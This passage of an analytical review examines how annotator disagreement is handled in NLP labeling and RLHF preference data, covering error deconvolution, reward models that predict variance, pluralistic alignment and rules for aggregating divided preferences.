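| Gab Hate Corpus, high | 0.717 | 0.654 |

On the Gab posts, then, imputation did its damage where people disagreed, which is where the missing opinions matter most.

Imputation did help in one setting. The team took the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset, showed ChatGPT examples of each person's labeling, and asked it to predict one held-out label per person. Replacing the few real examples with 30 imputed ones raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.60 on sentiment and from 0.49 to 0.65 on one version of Social Chemistry. On politeness, which has 25 possible ratings, it halved the score from 0.14 to 0.07.

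These results come from about 30 answers per dataset, and the team reported only the best prompt for each condition, so the small gains elsewhere are weak evidence. Combining real and imputed examples often did worse than using imputed examples alone, and the team could not explain why. Lowmanstone and colleagues also warn that synthetic opinions might discourage teams from asking real people. I take that warning seriously because of how the method treats unusual annotators.

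### Separating mistakes from perspectives

The strongest objection to all these methods is that keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. A model with an output for each annotator will learn a careless annotator's habits as closely as a thoughtful annotator's values, and a jury chosen from those annotators may include both.

One remedy is to ask people the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define an annotator's primary label as the one she would give most often if she judged an item many times, attentively and with no memory of her earlier answers. Let p be the probability that any one of her labels differs from it. On a yes-or-no task, her two answers conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

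r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If annotators contradict themselves 25 percent of the time, as Abercrombie and colleagues found, p is about 0.146, meaning that roughly one label in seven differs from the annotator's settled view.

The next step removes the expected slips from the observed split. If a share s of annotators chose a label, the estimated share who really hold that view is

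s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p), or 0 if this is negative

With p at 0.146, a dissent of one third shrinks to 26 percent, and a dissent of one tenth disappears. The method estimates p separately for items with different levels of disagreement, which should preserve small minorities on texts where people rarely make mistakes. But because it uses only the share of annotators who dissent and doesn't track individuals, it can't distinguish a careless dissenter from one who thought carefully about the text.

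Many datasets contain no repeated questions. For these, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's label from the labels of similar annotators and treat any label that differs from the prediction as a slip. They acknowledge that this works badly for people whose views are stable but not shared by a group. Aroyo and Welty's filter for bad workers has much the same weakness.

Annotators still disagree considerably after noise is removed. Published classifiers for toxic comments had scored up to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but even an ideal classifier that always gave the majority answer could score only 0.73 against people's primary labels.

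Repetition also can't catch an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way every time. Knowing her reasons helps. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither, and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without being told who wrote them. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

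In one pair, the first sentence states that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second states that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "true", but all four later rejected that answer. Two answered "neither" because a low price doesn't determine the maximum, and all four accepted that. The fourth answered "false" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. She later rejected her own reasoning, so her label counts as an error under the rule, although two of the other three accepted it and a vote among them would have kept the label.

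By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing the labels and explanations rejected in these judgments raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a chance-corrected score similar to kappa. Considerable disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 valid labels per pair.

The data also show that rare labels are often not mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 rarest, 42 were errors. Deleting all 100 would have removed 58 labels that at least one annotator who had chosen them still defended. Ranking by the other annotators' approvals of the explanations did only slightly better, with 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4 found 46 when it judged the explanations.

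This is the best support so far for Wan's 2025 proposal to collect reasons, though the task was mostly about logic. When annotators judge offensiveness, one who abandons her label after reading three opposing explanations may have noticed a mistake, or she may have given in. The procedure is also expensive. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 pairs, for a total of roughly 20 minutes of paid work per pair across all annotators.

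Annotators' reasons may not reveal a stable personal perspective, either. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, a 2026 study, examined labels and explanations from four annotators on each of two tasks. Individual patterns were weak in single annotations and became detectable only after the researchers reduced the influence of the text itself.

### Asking language models to predict the split

It would be much cheaper if a language model could predict how annotators will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 setups. These combined five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of getting an answer (asking for a percentage, or asking for a label ten times and counting the results).

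The three kinds of reasoning were direct answers from an ordinary chat model, step-by-step reasoning from the same model, and reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The data covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and which chatbot responses people preferred.

The most informative test used texts on which between a third and a half of the annotators held the minority view. This table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual shares when the prompt had no worked examples. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained on thousands of human labels.

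| Dataset | Direct answer | Step by step | Trained on verifiable rewards | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards significantly harms predictions on contested texts. Models with this training did better than ordinary models in only 18 percent of the 50 controlled comparisons. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because these models did worse than ordinary models thinking step by step on all five datasets, but better than ordinary models answering directly on four. On randomly chosen texts, the results were mixed.

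The minority share was always between a third and a half, so answering "50 percent" every time would have missed by at most 16.7 points. Every language model in the table had a larger average error, so the models evidently failed to recognize many contested texts as contested.

Forty cases that Ni and colleagues read closely suggest a possible reason. In 85 percent of them, the models trained on verifiable rewards treated all annotators as if they would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models accounted for people's different backgrounds.

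The reasoning models were DeepSeek's R1 series from early 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed. But Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They find that long reasoning increasingly determines a model's top answer, while the spread across the other answers depends mostly on the model's tendencies before reasoning.

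## Disagreement in preference data and RLHF

A reward model learns to score responses from annotators' choices between them, and the usual method preserves little of their disagreement.

### One score for everybody

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each response A has a single reward, r_A, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

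P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 50 percent when the rewards are equal and approaches 100 percent as A's lead grows.

Suppose ten people compare A and B, and six choose A. These votes are most likely when the formula gives 0.6, so training fits a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

Two different groups could have voted this way. In one, all ten people are undecided, and each would pick A six times out of ten. In the other, six people firmly want A and four firmly want B. Training minimizes −6 ln P − 4 ln(1 − P) for both groups, so the fitted difference is 0.41 in each case. But giving everyone A would fail the same four people in the divided group every time, while people in the undecided group wouldn't much mind getting either response. A single round of votes can't distinguish the groups, but asking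 everyone again would, because only the undecided people would change their answers.

Taking the majority label before training erases even the 6-to-4 split. Once the label is "A", a larger difference in reward between the two responses always fits that pair better, and only the other training examples and limits on training keep the difference from growing.

Even with the modest difference of 0.41, the trained model may rarely give the answer the four preferred. RLHF usually also penalizes the language model for drifting from its original behavior, with a weight β on the penalty. If the original model gave only A and B, equally often, the optimal odds of giving A would be 1.5^(1/β) to 1. The trained model would then give A 60 percent of the time with β at 1, and 98 percent of the time with β at 0.1.

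*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further possibility that some annotators have no preference until someone asks for one. On this view, a team should find out how well formed the preferences are before deciding how to combine them.

### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

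Annotators favored different responses in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. The researchers read 100 such pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
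|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
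| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6, so classifying disagreements was partly a matter of judgment.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. This supports Wan's claim that disagreement is signal, but much of it concerns fairly mundane preferences. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and annotators split between a response that described the server and one that acted as the server. A length setting would resolve the first disagreement and a follow-up question would resolve the second, without anyone having to decide whose values count.

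Refusals are the cause of disagreement most likely to involve moral values, but they hardly appear in HelpSteer2. They are more common in MultiPref, probably largely because it includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. The amount of moral disagreement in a preference dataset therefore depends heavily on the content of its prompts.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take a stronger position than Wan. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, they argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation between annotators as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), explicitly including differences over style. That is hard to defend when the dispute is over bullet points. They also ask teams to release each annotator's preferences, which is sensible even if one rejects that argument, since Zhang and colleagues could not have done their study without such data.

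### Reward models that miss the split

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They found that a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote did not give divisive pairs smaller reward differences than unanimous ones, though in principle it could have.

They also built an alternative that predicts an average reward and a variance for each response. It learns from all the annotators' labels, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. In this table, "accuracy" is how often the model favored the response that an annotator chose. "Detection" is the chance that it ranks a strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a pair that annotators agreed on, so random guessing would score 0.5.

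| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

Keeping every label did not help the Bradley-Terry model, possibly because rewards depend partly on features such as length. If longer answers win slightly more often on average, a pair with very different lengths gets a large reward difference, and those are also the pairs people disagree on. Modeling the variance improved detection without reducing accuracy, though a score of 0.615 is still weak.

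The same problem affects evaluation. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the pairs that divided people and 73 percent of the pairs on which they agreed.

### How the question creates disagreement

Some disagreement depends on how researchers ask for judgments. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses. The same two annotators judged each pair twice, once by rating each response and once by choosing between them. The size of their disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. A low correlation is partly to be expected because having two annotators per pair makes the measure noisy, but the result still raises doubts about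 treating disagreement as a fixed property of a text and its readers.

A forced choice can also create apparent conflict, because two people who find both responses acceptable may pick different ones. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined.

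On 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants who judged them, so picking one winner would discard a response with majority support. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign of coexisting cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80 percent of prompts. The 79 percent figure therefore gives no evidence about culture. The participants' written justifications are better evidence of cultural differences.

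### Collecting reasons along with choices

Wan's proposal for preference data also relies on written reasons. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan and colleagues argue that ordinary labels carry little detail because of how annotation projects work. Typically, crowd workers with little context apply ready-made labels to fixed units of text until the dataset is large enough. Qualitative researchers instead choose which passages to label, and stop when new material yields no new ideas.

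They illustrate their recommendations with a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses from a model and chose the more harmful of two. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and agreed with the workers about 63 percent of the time.

In the example, a user asks what card skimming is. Response A explains that a thief uses a device to steal card details, and mentions a camera and secretly reading the card's data. Response B says only that card skimming is the use of an electronic device to capture credit card information. A social worker and a lawyer judge A more harmful because it gives too much detail about a crime. A journalist chooses B, because A's tone warns the reader and B's does not. The five recommendations apply as follows:

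1. Reward annotators for interpretation. The three receive extra money or some form of verification for explaining their views.
2. Let annotators extend the labels. The social worker adds that B is also highly harmful, because it has no warning at all.
3. Run a pilot within the research team. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers label examples themselves, anticipate that people will care about safety and tone, and improve the instructions.
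4. Ask about positionality, beyond basic demographics. The social worker values social responsibility, the lawyer safety and the journalist clarity.
5. Ask for the reasons behind each choice.

A two-to-one vote would give only a Bradley-Terry difference of ln(2), or about 0.69. The annotators' reasons show two separate concerns, detail and warning, and suggest a third response that nobody was offered: a brief definition with a warning, which would meet most of the objections.

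Wan and colleagues imagined this scenario, and no social worker, lawyer or journalist took part. Real people's reasons may not fit their professions so neatly. For instance, none of the three notices that A wrongly claims a camera can read a magnetic stripe.

The paper also doesn't specify how a reward model should use the reasons. A team could convert them into separate scores for detail and warning, or feed the text of each reason to the model. Each option needs its own training method, and with separate scores someone must decide how much weight to give the warning score.

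### Cost, AI feedback and privacy

The obvious objection is cost, and Wan and colleagues note that the Anthropic project spent over $60,000 on annotators. They reply that a smaller dataset can be enough if it is rich and representative, and that teams can choose the recommendations they can afford.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues needed 20 minutes per item. At that rate, a rough estimate for annotating 10,000 pairs is $37,000, assuming pay of $11 an hour (roughly what requesters paid on average in 2018, by a figure that Wan and colleagues cite). The cost could be several times greater, because chatbot responses take longer to read than the short sentences in that study and the first recommendation calls for higher pay. A large AI company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not. The claim that a smaller dataset would do as well is untested.

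Having an AI system supply the preferences would be cheaper. Wan and colleagues would let AI take over more of the descriptive work, but they regard people's interpretations as difficult to replace. Dsouza and Kovatchev offer some support for this view. They found that language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, so AI feedback could narrow the range of opinion. The card-skimming case is poor evidence that interpretations are hard to replace, because the researchers made up all three reasons themselves, and a current language model could easily write similar ones if told to answer as a lawyer or a journalist. But the model couldn't establish how many real lawyers think that way.

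The privacy problem is harder to solve. An annotator's profession, beliefs and life experience, together with explanations in her own words, could identify her even without a name. Wan and colleagues call for informed consent, fair pay, openness about how the data will be used, and anonymization where possible. Consent helps, but removing identifying details would often remove what makes an annotator's perspective informative.

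### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who has collected all this still has to decide what the chatbot should do with it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. The question about Malaysia's independence shows how they differ.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, so it would explain both 1957 and 1963. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of someone from Sabah. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 percent of Malaysians would say 1957, it gives that answer in 70 percent of conversations.

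Annotator distributions are most directly relevant to distributional pluralism, because they supply the percentages a model is meant to match. They can help with Overton pluralism by showing which answers have substantial support, but votes on two responses don't measure support for a reasonable answer that neither contains. Steering a model toward a group's views also requires knowing who the annotators are.

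Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than conversation, because a person who asks one question gets one answer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that it would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that someone must choose which population the model should match.

They found signs that alignment training moves models' answers away from people's. On multiple-choice questions about values and opinions, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of Americans rose from 0.36 before the training to 0.52 after it, where 0 is a perfect match. Most of the other models they tested showed the same pattern.

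Training on survey results can reverse this, but with side effects. Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the distribution of Americans' answers to political questions in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. On a different distance measure, its average gap was 0.13 on questions it had not seen, while the original model's was 0.22 across the whole dataset. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

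Wan helped organize workshops on these questions in both 2024 and 2026. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page lists her among nine organizers of the 2024 meeting at that machine learning conference, where the program included the team behind *Diverging Preferences*. The 2026 meeting was at ICML, another machine learning conference, and its site, the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic AI* (2026), lists Taylor Sorensen and Dongyeop Kang, Wan's 2023 co-author, among her fellow organizers. In the abstract on ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page, the organizing committee calls current alignment methods insufficient for capturing the full range of conflicting human values. Because the statement is the committee's, it is better evidence of whom Wan works with than of her own position.

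### Training on divergent ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether keeping disagreement changes how a model behaves. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. There were 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with about three raters each. The team then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. They handled disagreement in five ways:

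| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each pair | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But keeping every rating also gave about three times as many training examples as majority voting. Requiring full agreement removed about 85 percent of the pairs.

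The fairer comparison is between averaging and majority voting, which both produce one rating per pair. Averaging still did 45 percent better, so the minority ratings contained something useful. This was probably their intensity, because an average doesn't show who dissented or whether anyone did. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The result is good evidence against majority voting, but weaker evidence for preserving perspectives.

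The measure of success is also not very pluralistic, because GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of every output and the winning method was the one that scored best with that single judge. Among the human raters, however, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced more toxic output.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise choices alone can't determine the scale of a reward model that predicts an average and a variance. If every average reward and standard deviation were ten times as large, people would vote the same way. They therefore also label each response as above or below two fixed quality thresholds, which is enough to determine both the average and the variance. They report better reward models and better RLHF results on four datasets, including MultiPref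 and HelpSteer2. However, their threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so part of what their model learns about the spread of opinion doesn't come from people.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to the same two datasets. It estimates each annotator's reliability, infers one robust label per pair, and reports performance gains. Like Aroyo and Welty's filter for bad workers, this method could misclassify a consistent minority view as carelessness.

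### Whose preference should prevail

Like jury learning, these methods don't determine what to do about a disagreement once a model has represented it. Suppose six people value response A at 9 out of 10 and response B at 1, four people value A at 1 and B at 9, and all ten value a compromise, C, at 5 (the numbers are invented).

| Response | Average value | Value to the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
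| A | 5.8 | 1 |
| B | 4.2 | 1 |
| C | 5.0 | 5 |

A developer who maximizes the average chooses A, and one who protects the worst-off person chooses C, even though both have a complete and accurate record of what all ten people want. More data about the annotators would not settle which rule is right. Sorensen and colleagues say that their roadmap doesn't determine to whom a model should be aligned.

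*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a paper for the first of the workshops Wan helped organize, separates the choice of values from the question of who has legitimate authority to make it and by what process. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", where a superficial appeal to diversity hides a system that still serves one set of values. A company could collect reasons from a thousand annotators, model all their differences, then pick the averaging rule without telling anyone.

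Outsiders would have trouble noticing this because the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to a survey cited by Xu and colleagues.
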